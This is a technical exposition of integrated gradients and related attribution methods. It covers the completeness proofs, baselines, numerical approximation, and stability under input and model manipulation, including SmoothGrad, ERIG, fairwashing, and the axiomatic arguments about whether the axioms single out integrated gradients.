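Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Assume for now that F has continuous derivatives, and record its value along the line from the baseline to the input:

g(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′))

At t = 0 this is F(x′), and at t = 1 it is F(x). As t grows, feature i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))

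Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′). On the right, the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and the integral of term i is IGᵢ. Therefore

F(x) − F(x′) = IG₁ + … + IGₙ

IG satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance because the gradient does, and averaging along the line and multiplying by a fixed distance preserve all three. Sensitivity(a) follows from completeness, since unchanged features get zero attribution.

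The proof of completeness also works for a curved path γ(t) from baseline to input, if the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ outside the integral is replaced by the speed γ′ᵢ(t) inside it. This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, so every path method satisfies completeness. Changing the path between the same endpoints can change the individual scores but not their total. In the running example, F = x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (2, 3), moving x₁ first and then x₂ gives scores of (2, 18), and the opposite order gives (20, 0).

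These two paths follow the edges of a rectangle, and the Shapley value averages over such paths. Sun and Sundararajan relate this average to the straight line. If we divide the change in each feature into many small steps and take all the steps in a random order, most of the resulting zigzags stay close to the straight line. For sufficiently regular functions, their average score therefore tends to the Aumann–Shapley score as the steps shrink.

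The proof does not require the features to be the network's inputs. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, use this to compute IG scores for the frequencies in a signal. They built a small network with one filter for frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another for those above, and gave it pure waves of around 1 Hz or 4 Hz. Scores for individual moments rose and fell periodically and explained little, while scores for frequencies identified the component that the network had detected. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, is linear, so a straight line between two signals is also a straight line between their spectra. Both sets of scores therefore divide the same change in output along the same path. The value at each frequency is a complex number, and Kechris and colleagues treat its real and imaginary parts as two features and add their scores.

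### The running example and the saturated function

For F = x₁ + x₁·x₂², the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) consists of the points (2t, 3t). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 + x₂², which equals 1 + 9t² on the line. The average of t² from 0 to 1 is ⅓, so the average derivative is 4, and

IG₁ = 2·4 = 8

The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2·x₁·x₂, or 12t² on the line. Its average is also 4, so

IG₂ = 3·4 = 12

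The scores are (8, 12) and add up to 20, the full change in output. Gradient times input gave (20, 36). The degree rule from the previous section gives the same scores as integrated gradients. The term x₁ has degree 1 and contributes (2, 0). The term x₁·x₂² has degree 3, so its gradient times input, (18, 36), is divided by 3 to give (6, 12).

For the saturated function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average derivative is ½, so the score is 2·½ = 1, which equals the full rise in output.

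### Integrated gradients of a ReLU network

The saturated function is a simple case of a rule for all ReLU networks whose other layers are affine. The gradient of such a network is constant within each region of input space. Suppose the line crosses K regions and spends a fraction λₖ of its length in region k, where the derivative with respect to feature i is wᵢₖ. The integral from 0 to 1 then splits into K pieces, and piece k contributes λₖ·wᵢₖ. This gives

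IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·(λ₁·wᵢ₁ + … + λ_K·wᵢ_K)

IG therefore averages the gradients of the regions the line crosses, weighting each by the fraction of the line inside it. The depot prices are the same kind of average, over two regions with weights of one half. Gradient times input uses only the gradient of the last region, which contains the input.

IG averages gradients only along the line from the baseline to the input, so regions that the line does not enter have no effect on the result. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the line (t, 3t), x₁ is smaller everywhere past the baseline, so the gradient there is (1, 0) and IG gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley value is (½, ½), because it averages over the two orders in which the features can switch to their input values, and in either order the output rises from 0 to 1 only at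 the second switch. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

### Lines that run along a kink

A line can cross from one region into another without causing a problem, because a single point does not affect an integral. But IG has no value for max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because that line runs along a border. A tiny change that makes one input larger than the other gives IG a value again, but the larger input gets all the credit, so the result depends on the direction of the change.

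Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, such as max(x₁, x₂). This condition isn't sufficient, because the line from the baseline to the input has no volume in the input space, so a function can meet the condition without being differentiable anywhere on the line. The derivatives need to exist almost everywhere on the line itself.

The economists knew of this problem. Samet and colleagues used the same function and the same point (1, 1) to show that the Aumann–Shapley formula can break down. They then proved that the cost functions of transport problems avoid this. These functions have kinks only on a finite number of planes, none of which passes through zero, so a line from zero crosses each plane at most once. Neural networks don't have this guarantee. In a ReLU network without bias terms, for example, all the planes where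 the first layer creates kinks pass through zero.

Replacing each ReLU with a softplus gives a network that is differentiable everywhere:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(αz))/α

Softplus approaches ReLU as α grows. In 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that the IG scores of the softplus network then converge to those of the ReLU network, provided that the line from baseline to input lies in a certain set of inputs, except for points of total length zero. This set covers all of the input space except a part of zero volume. Within it, the ReLU network is locally equal to an analytic function, and the softplus gradients converge to that function's gradient. The gradients therefore converge at almost every point of the line, and because they stay bounded, their integrals converge too. The theorem also covers max layers, because max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

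The condition is necessary for a well-defined answer, because softplus scores on a kink depend on how the network is written, which violates implementation invariance. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ both equal max(x₁, x₂), since applying ReLU twice changes nothing. With softplus in place of ReLU, the first has the gradient (½, ½) on the diagonal for every α, so its IG scores at (1, 1) are (½, ½). In the second, the inner softplus outputs ln(2)/α on the diagonal instead of 0, and the outer one has a slope of ⅔ there. The slope with respect to x₁ is then ½·⅔ = ⅓, and the scores are (⅓, ⅔) for every α.

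Software returns an answer even at a kink, commonly by setting the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. With that convention, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, while ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it all to x₁. Both answers satisfy completeness, so checking the total does not reveal the problem.

### Approximating the integral

To approximate the integral, Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient over the m points t = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1:

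IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·(1/m)·Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

This rule divides the line into m equal intervals and takes the gradient at the end of each. Taking it at the middle of each interval costs the same and is much more accurate for smooth functions. The running example, whose exact scores are (8, 12), shows the difference:

| Number of points | Scores from interval ends | Total | Scores from midpoints | Total |
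|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20.00, 36.00) | 56.00 | (6.50, 9.00) | 15.50 |
| 10 | (8.93, 13.86) | 22.79 | (7.99, 11.97) | 19.96 |
| 100 | (8.09, 12.18) | 20.27 | (8.00, 12.00) | 20.00 |

For a smooth function, evaluating the gradient at the interval ends gives an error in the total of roughly [g′(1) − g′(0)]/(2m), so using ten times as many points reduces the error by a factor of ten. With midpoints, the same increase reduces it by a factor of about a hundred.

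In a ReLU network, the sum replaces each weight λₖ with the share of the points that land in region k. With m evenly spaced points, this share differs from λₖ by at most 1/m. For the saturated function, the rising part is half of the line, but only two of five points placed at the interval ends land in it, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. The errors add up when a line passes through many narrow regions with very different gradients.

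Saturation makes evenly spaced points less efficient. In the 2016 experiment, the class score of most images levelled off by the time brightness reached about a fifth of its full level. With 20 points at the interval ends, only four fall in that first fifth, where most of the change in score happens. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation network because it was highly non-linear.

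Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness to check the approximation, by adding up the approximate scores, comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′), and increasing m if the two differ too much. If the line avoids the kinks, a large gap means that m is too small. Errors can cancel, however, so individual scores may be inaccurate even when the gap is small. For F = x₁² − x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), evaluating the gradient only at the input gives scores of (2, −2). Their total, 0, is correct, but the exact scores are (1, −1). Doubling m to see whether the individual scores change is therefore a useful further check.

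### Choosing a baseline

Zero demand is an obvious baseline in cost sharing, but most networks have no equally obvious one. The choice matters because a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, whatever its derivative. In the running example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the scores from (8, 12) to (0, 18). x₁ now scores zero, although the derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is still 10 at the input.

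Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, even in a picture of a blackbird. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. One remedy they list, from a TensorFlow tutorial, is to average the scores from the two baselines.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores can be read as dividing the output itself. They add that this isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's output for "elephant" is zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the scores for a picture of an elephant could reflect features of the altered microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal. A black image and an image of random noise both meet this requirement, though Sundararajan and colleagues thought that black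 might show edges more cleanly.

For text, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the all-zero vector as the baseline. No actual word has this vector, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. This argument depends on how training shapes the vectors, so it needs to be checked for each new model.

### Averaging over many baselines

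Instead of relying on a single baseline, one can draw a baseline X′ at random from a chosen distribution and average the scores:

EGᵢ(x) = average of IGᵢ(x, X′) over the random baseline X′

Lundstrom and colleagues report that Erion and colleagues proposed this method, expected gradients, in 2021. It uses training images as the baselines because plain black and white images are unlike anything in the training data. A black pixel can then receive a nonzero score, because the same pixel is not black in every baseline. The points between each baseline and the input are still artificial, because they are blends of the two images.

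The method averages over the baseline and the position t on the line, so a program can draw both at random for each gradient it computes, without evaluating a full integral for every baseline. The estimate becomes more accurate with more draws.

Lundstrom and colleagues worked out which axioms survive. Linearity, dummy and implementation invariance carry over unchanged, because they hold for every baseline and averaging preserves them. Completeness takes a new form:

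EG₁ + … + EGₙ = F(x) − average of F(X′)

The scores now account for the difference between the output F(x) and the average of F(X′) over the baselines. Sensitivity(a) also changes to use this average. If the baselines differ from the input in only one feature, that feature must get a non-zero score whenever F(x) differs from the average. If the two are equal, the feature can score zero even when every baseline gives a different output from the input.

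Scores from different baselines can also cancel when averaged. In the running example, the baseline (0, 0) gives (8, 12). From the baseline (4, 0), where the output is 4, the line to (2, 3) gives (−8, 24). If the two baselines are equally likely, the expected gradients are (0, 18), which sum to the output of 20 minus the average baseline output of 2. The feature x₁ scores zero even though its value of 2 raises the output compared with a value of 0 and lowers it compared with a value of 4. Users who need to tell such a feature from an irrelevant one have to look at the scores for each baseline before averaging.

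## How stable gradient attributions are under small changes

Two almost identical inputs with the same output can get completely different attributions. The function max(x₁, x₂) equals 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. With a baseline of (0, 0), gradient times input and IG also switch all the credit from x₁ to x₂. Each attribution is correct at its own point, because the output depends on x₁ at the first and x₂ at the second, but someone who sees only one of them will misjudge how the function behaves nearby.

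The gradient jumps here because a kink separates the two points, and a deep ReLU network can have a very large number of kinks.

### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how depth affects these jumps. They built networks with one input, 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative moved like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the derivative at one input gave almost no information about the derivative at the next.

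They also proved how fast the similarity disappears. The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over all routes from input to output that pass only through active ReLUs, and each route contributes the product of its weights. Suppose that each of two inputs activates half the ReLUs in every layer, and that a quarter are active for both, as if coin tosses decided. Over L layers, a fraction 1/2ᴸ of the routes is then open for each input and a fraction 1/4ᴸ for both. With random weights, only the shared routes make the two derivatives alike, so their correlation is

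(1/4ᴸ) / (1/2ᴸ) = 1/2ᴸ

After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline to (3/4)ᴸ, and with batch normalisation it falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

The theorem concerns networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theorem also assumes that a quarter of the ReLUs are active for both inputs in a pair. This is typical of most pairs, but very close neighbours usually share more. Evidence about trained classifiers therefore has to come from experiments.

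### Attacks on the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that alter its attribution but not its predicted label. They tested saliency, IG and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet images that a trained SqueezeNet classified correctly. They limited how much any pixel could change and altered each image in 300 small steps, each in a direction that made the attribution less like the original. From the images that still had the same label, they kept the one whose attribution differed most from the original.

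One version of the attack lowered the scores of the highest-scoring pixels, another moved the centre of the heatmap, and a third shifted the scores into a chosen part of the image. With all three methods, changes people could not see made the heatmaps highlight very different parts of the image.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new heatmap in advance. In each run they picked two random ImageNet images and altered one until its attribution matched that of the other. If x̃ is the altered image, A* the target attribution and F the list of all class outputs, they minimised

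‖A(x̃) − A*‖² + γ·‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖²

The first term pulls the attribution towards the target, the second keeps the outputs the same, and γ sets the balance between them. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network, so they, like Ghorbani and colleagues, replaced ReLU with softplus during the search and then tested the result on the original network.

Dombrowski and colleagues altered images to make their heatmaps match chosen targets, using 100 images for each of six methods, including saliency, gradient times input and IG, on a VGG-16 network. The network's predicted labels stayed the same, the median change in its outputs was around 0.001, and the heatmaps closely resembled the targets. In one example, a photograph of a dog produced the heatmap of a cat, and in another, the heatmap showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". Three other networks gave similar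 results.

IG averages gradients along a line, but this offers little protection because moving the input moves the whole line. A completeness check doesn't reveal the attack either, since the output stays almost the same and so the scores must still add up to almost the same total. But these are worst cases found by deliberate search, and they don't show how much attributions differ between two ordinary photographs of the same scene.

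### Curvature of the surface of constant output

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attacks geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attack that keeps the output constant moves along this surface, so the gradient can turn quickly only where the surface bends sharply.

Curvature measures the bending. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and moving a distance s along it turns the perpendicular by s/r radians. A surface in many dimensions has several principal curvatures, which describe how it bends in different directions. Let λ be the one with the largest absolute value near x, and let n = ∇F/‖∇F‖ be the gradient rescaled to length 1. For a network with softplus activations, which come closer to ReLU as their parameter α grows, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

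‖n(x̃) − n(x)‖ ≤ |λ|·d(x, x̃) ≤ α·C·d(x, x̃)

Here d(x, x̃) is the length of the shortest path from x to x̃ within the surface. The constant C depends on the network's weights and on the smallest length of the gradient nearby, which must be greater than zero.

The function max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ shows where the factor α comes from. The curve on which it equals 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees at once. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, but the slope of softplus rises gradually, at a rate of at most α/4. Replacing ReLU with softplus therefore rounds the corner, and on the diagonal the curvature becomes α/√2. The smaller α is, the less the gradient changes between the two points from the start of this section:

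| α | Gradient at (1, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.000, 1.000) |
| 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) |
| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

In a deep network, the second derivatives are sums of terms that each contain a factor of α. The curvature is the second derivative along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so its bound is also proportional to α.

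The bound grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU, so it gives no guarantee for ReLU networks. Even for softplus, C can be very large because it contains products of the sizes of the weights in all layers. Two images that differ only slightly can also be far apart when distance is measured along a curved surface.

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to keep the ReLU network for predictions but compute attributions from a copy that uses softplus with an α of about 1. In experiments, this recovered the original heatmaps of manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the softplus copy were less successful. However, the attributions then describe the copy, and its IG scores converge to those of the ReLU network only as α grows, which brings the sharp corners back.

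### When integrated gradients is stable

A function is Lipschitz continuous if moving its input by a distance d never changes its value by more than a fixed constant times d. Lundstrom and colleagues proved in 2022 that integrated gradients (IG) scores are Lipschitz continuous in the input for some models but not for others.

Their example of a model without it is F = |x₁ − x₂|, with baseline (0, 0). The inputs (1, 1.01) and (1, 0.99) both give an output of 0.01. On the line to the first input, x₂ is larger than x₁ past the baseline, so the gradient is (−1, 1) and the IG scores are (−1, 1.01). On the line to the second input, the gradient is (1, −1) and the scores are (1, −0.99). The score of x₁ changes by 2 however close the two inputs are to the diagonal, so no constant is large enough.

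The kink has such a large effect because it passes through the baseline, so each line from the baseline stays entirely on one side. If a line instead crosses a kink at an angle, moving the input slightly only shifts the crossing point, and the share of the line in each region changes gradually. The same problem occurs in ReLU networks without bias terms when the baseline is zero. Their IG scores then equal gradient times input, so averaging along the line does not soften the jumps.

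IG is Lipschitz continuous if the gradient is. Suppose that L is a Lipschitz constant for the gradient, that M is the largest absolute value of ∂F/∂xᵢ, and that feature i ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ. Then the score IGᵢ is Lipschitz continuous with a constant of at most

M + ½·|bᵢ − aᵢ|·L

The first term accounts for the change in xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the second for the change in the average derivative. The factor ½ appears because the lines to the two inputs start at the same baseline, so corresponding points on them are on average half as far apart as the inputs.

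The product x₁·x₂, with both features between 0 and 1, meets this condition. Its gradient (x₂, x₁) has L = 1 and M = 1, so the theorem gives a constant of 1.5. With baseline (0, 0), the score of x₁ is x₁·x₂/2, and its slope never exceeds 0.71. Softplus networks on a bounded set of inputs also meet the condition, although L can grow with α.

### SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced a method that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input:

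SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇F(x + ε)

Here ε adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains the clearer heatmaps by saying that the fluctuations cancel while the main signal remains. A more exact description is that SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred version of the model,

F_σ(x) = average of F(x + ε)

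This blurs F as a function of all its features, and does not mean blurring the image. To see why, increase feature i by a small h. The change in F_σ divided by h is the average, over the noise, of the change in F(x + ε) divided by h. As h shrinks to zero, each of these ratios approaches ∂F/∂xᵢ(x + ε), so

∇F_σ(x) = average of ∇F(x + ε)

The argument also works for ReLU networks, because x + ε almost never lies on a kink and the ratios never exceed the network's steepest slope.

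For the running example, F = x₁ + x₁·x₂², averaging (x₂ + ε₂)² over the noise gives x₂² + σ², so the blurred function is x₁ + x₁·(x₂² + σ²). At (2, 3), SmoothGrad gives (10 + σ², 12) and the plain gradient gives (10, 12). *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) derives extra terms like this σ² from a Taylor series and concludes that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. But that series is an expansion of the blurred function's gradient, so the two descriptions agree wherever the series applies. In a ReLU network, the higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the series misses the change in gradient that SmoothGrad produces when the noise moves a copy of the input across a kink, which the blurred function does account for.

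Blurring makes the gradient Lipschitz continuous even if F has kinks. Let K be the maximum length of ∇F. Moving x by a distance d shifts the normal distribution of the noisy copies by d, and the total difference between the shifted and original probability densities is at most 0.8·d/σ. The average gradient therefore changes by at most 0.8·K·d/σ. For max(x₁, x₂) with σ = 0.1, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the two points from the start become about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53).

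Dombrowski and colleagues found that averaging the output of a single ReLU over input noise gives exactly a softplus if the noise follows a certain bell-shaped distribution, close to the normal one. For deeper networks, they observed only that averaging over noise and using softplus give similar heatmaps and similar resistance to attack.

SmoothGrad has two drawbacks. It takes more computation, typically 10 to 50 gradients instead of one, and its scores depend on gradients at points around the input, not only at the input itself. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the derivative at x = 1.05 is 0. With σ = 0.1, about 31% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the derivative is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.31. SmoothGrad does not solve saturation, since at x = 2 almost no copies fall below 1 and the score is still practically 0.

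*SmoothGrad* also applied the averaging to IG, which made the heatmaps look more coherent. Because IG satisfies completeness, the averaged scores add up to F_σ(x) − F(x′) instead of F(x) − F(x′). Averaging over 50 noisy copies, with 200 points on each line, takes 10,000 gradients.

### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, sought stability without the extra gradients. Their method, ERIG, follows the straight line from baseline to input and divides each small change in the output among the features. If gᵢ is the partial derivative with respect to feature i at a point on the line, the feature's share there is

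wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / (exp(g₁²/τ) + … + exp(gₙ²/τ))

The shares add up to 1 at every point, so ERIG satisfies completeness. A large value of the parameter τ makes the shares nearly equal, and a small value concentrates the credit on the features with the steepest slopes.

Myana and colleagues proved a bound on how much the scores change when the input moves by a small vector η. Let K and L be Lipschitz constants for F and its gradient, and D the distance from the baseline to the input. Leaving out terms of order ‖η‖², the change is at most

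(K + ½·L·D)·‖η‖ + K²·L·D·‖η‖/(2τ)

The first term bounds the effect of changes in the output along the line, and the second bounds the effect of changes in the shares. Only the second term depends on τ, and it shrinks as τ grows. The theorem assumes a Lipschitz gradient, which ReLU networks don't have.

The experiments cover eleven convolutional and transformer networks. ERIG's attributions were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, and up to four orders of magnitude more stable than those of IG. In tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores, ERIG did about as well as the strongest alternatives. SmoothGrad did worst on all six networks in a test that reveals the highest-scoring pixels first and records the rise in confidence. On a ResNet-101, it scored 0.18, against 0.40 for IG and 0.49 for ERIG. However, this test measures much larger changes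 than the small ones around the input that SmoothGrad measures.

Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable. ERIG moves partway towards such uniform scores. For example, if F = x₁ and a second feature has no effect, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), then with τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, the scores are about (0.58, 0.42). The irrelevant feature gets 42% of the credit, so ERIG violates dummy, which IG satisfies. Tests based on the order of the pixels do not penalise this, because the irrelevant feature still ranks last.

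### Altering the model instead of the input

The owner of a model can also change its attributions while leaving its predictions on real data the same. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that discriminates against women. Its model computes a score from gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and from income in rescaled units:

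F = 0.9·gender + 0.1·income

The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. Taxes are always 40% of income, so 0.4·income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it without changing a decision. Adding 1,000 times this quantity gives

F̃ = 0.9·gender + 400.1·income − 1,000·taxes

For a man with an income of 1, both models give a score of 1. Gradient times input gives (0.9, 0.1, 0) for the first model and (0.9, 400.1, −400) for the second, which makes gender look negligible in the second. IG with a zero baseline gives the same scores, because both models are linear. Adding the scores for income and taxes would reveal the manipulation, since they sum to 0.1 in both models.

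This works because the data occupy only part of the space of possible inputs. Image data, for example, may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. The model's outputs on this surface determine its derivatives along the surface, but not in other directions. For the same reason, attributions can differ between models retrained on correlated features, even when no one is trying to manipulate them.

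Anders and colleagues proved that for any model with bounded derivatives and any target attribution, another model exists that gives the same outputs on the data surface and has almost the target attribution. When all scores are rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error is at most d/D, where d is the dimension of the data surface and D is the dimension of the input space. The theorem covers the plain gradient, gradient times input and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It does not cover integrated gradients, whose integration path runs mostly outside the data surface.

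The evidence for IG is experimental. Anders and colleagues trained altered copies of image classifiers to keep the original outputs but produce a heatmap in the shape of the number 42. On three datasets of small images, the heatmaps' similarity to this target was around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered copy manipulated the heatmaps from the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG at once.

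The proposed defence keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the data surface, which is the same for both models. In the bank example, this gives both models scores of about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender again dominates. For images, the defence first requires estimating the directions of the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the CIFAR-10 dataset. The defence also violates dummy, because taxes receive a score of 0.03 in the original model, which does not use them.

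## Whether the axioms single out integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance, but so does the Shapley value. Justifying IG by its axioms therefore requires reasonable axioms that rule out the alternatives. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed to have done this in 2017, but their argument had two gaps. Later work closed them by adding axioms, some of which are harder to defend for a neural network than the original five.

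### Path methods

A path method replaces the straight line of IG with any curve γ(t) from the baseline (t = 0) to the input (t = 1), and gives feature i the score

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t))·γ′ᵢ(t) dt

where γ′ᵢ(t) is the speed at which feature i moves. At each moment, a feature earns its own derivative times its own movement. A path is monotone if no feature ever turns back on its way from its baseline value to its input value.

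For F = x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁. If the path raises x₁ first, the scores are (0, 1), because x₂ is still 0 while x₁ changes, and x₁ is already 1 when x₂ changes. If it raises x₂ first, they are (1, 0). At each point (t, t) on the diagonal path, both derivatives equal t, which averages ½ as t goes from 0 to 1, so the scores are (½, ½).

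Other paths divide the output differently. The score of x₁ is the integral of x₂ as x₁ moves from 0 to 1, which is the area under the path in the unit square, and the score of x₂ is the remainder. For example, the curve (t, t³) gives (¼, ¾). Since the area under a monotone path can be anything from 0 to 1, path methods can divide this output in any proportion.

Averaging the attributions from the two paths that move one feature at a time gives the Shapley value, which is also (½, ½) here. It equals the IG attribution for this product, but not for the earlier example, min(x₁, x₂).

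### The claim of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues first state that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then state that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes F, as in sigmoid(x₁ + x₂). A method preserves symmetry if it gives two symmetric features equal scores whenever their input values are equal and their baseline values are equal.

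They did not prove the first step but cited a theorem from Eric Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). As Lundstrom and colleagues restate it, the theorem assumes that the baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing, that the cost function has continuous derivatives and never falls when a demand rises, and that nobody's share is negative. Under these assumptions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The weights in the average may depend on the demands but not on the cost function.

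If an attribution method satisfies linearity and dummy, its score for feature i depends on the model F only through ∂F/∂xᵢ. Lundstrom and colleagues prove this for differentiable models in general. Suppose F and G have the same partial derivative with respect to feature i everywhere. Then F − G does not depend on feature i, so by dummy its score for that feature is zero, and by linearity feature i has the same score in F and G. This applies even to the Shapley value, although its usual formula contains no derivatives.

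### A path that doubles back

Friedman's assumptions do not hold for neural networks. A network's output can fall as a feature's value rises, and completeness then requires some scores to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that, without the ban on negative scores, the axioms do not require paths to be monotone.

Their counterexample is F = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). On the first leg, F stays at 0 because x₁ is 0. On the second, x₁ rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ is 1, so x₁ gets a score of 1. On the third, x₂ falls from 1 to 0 while x₁ is 1, so x₂ gets −1. The scores are (1, −1), which add up to the change in output, 0. Like every path method, this one satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. But every monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) keeps x₂ at 0 and gives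 scores of (0, 0), so no average of such paths can produce (1, −1).

The axioms even allow scores of any size. For the same function and the input (1, 1), a path can circle the unit square clockwise before following the diagonal. Each lap adds 1 to x₁'s score and subtracts 1 from x₂'s, so ten laps give (10.5, −9.5).

Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that every method that satisfies the axioms is still an average over paths, monotone or not, provided the paths have a limited length. Without that limit, the average can be infinite. For example, if a path with 2ᵏ laps has probability 1/2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each value of k adds 1 to the average score of x₁.

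The same gap affected two claims from 2020. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan added an axiom about changes of units and concluded that only path methods satisfy the longer list. Lundstrom and colleagues answered with a path that runs once around the square and then along the diagonal, stretched to fit any baseline and input. The resulting method satisfies the longer list, but for x₁·x₂² at (1, 1) it gives (−⅔, 5⁄3), so a feature that can only raise the output gets a negative score. Sundararajan and Najmi argued that linearity and the units axiom reduce every attribution problem to two cost-sharing problems. For a model with one feature, the rule that returns F(x′) − F(x) satisfies both axioms, but it assigns a negative share of a rising cost, which is not a valid cost share.

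### The symmetry step

The second step of the 2017 argument fails even for monotone paths. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount, Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that paths other than the straight line also preserve symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example for features between 0 and 1:

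γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Features that travel the same distance move together, so symmetry holds. A feature with a shorter distance to travel has covered a larger fraction of it at every point between the endpoints. For x₁·x₂ at the input (1, ½), with baseline (0, 0), the path is x₁ = t and x₂ = ½·t^¼, and the scores are (0.4, 0.1), while IG gives (0.25, 0.25).

A stronger symmetry axiom still does not single out integrated gradients. The axiom could require that exchanging the values of two symmetric features, in both the input and the baseline, also exchanges their scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another method that meets this requirement. It follows the straight line except between (1, 0) and (2, 1), where it moves x₁ first, and between their mirror images, where it moves x₂ first.

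### Four further axioms

The repairs use four more axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues introduced the first in 2022, and the other three come from the cost-sharing literature.

| Axiom | Requirement | Combined with | Methods that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-decreasing positivity | If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers F, no score is negative | Completeness, linearity, dummy | Averages of monotone path methods |
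| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's unit or zero point, in the model, input and baseline alike, leaves the scores unchanged | Symmetry, and the use of a single monotone path | IG |
| Proportionality | If F depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | IG |
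| Symmetric monotonicity | If the slope of F in feature i never exceeds the slope of G in feature j, then i's score for F, per unit of distance from the baseline, does not exceed j's for G. Unchanged features score zero | Completeness, linearity, dummy | IG |

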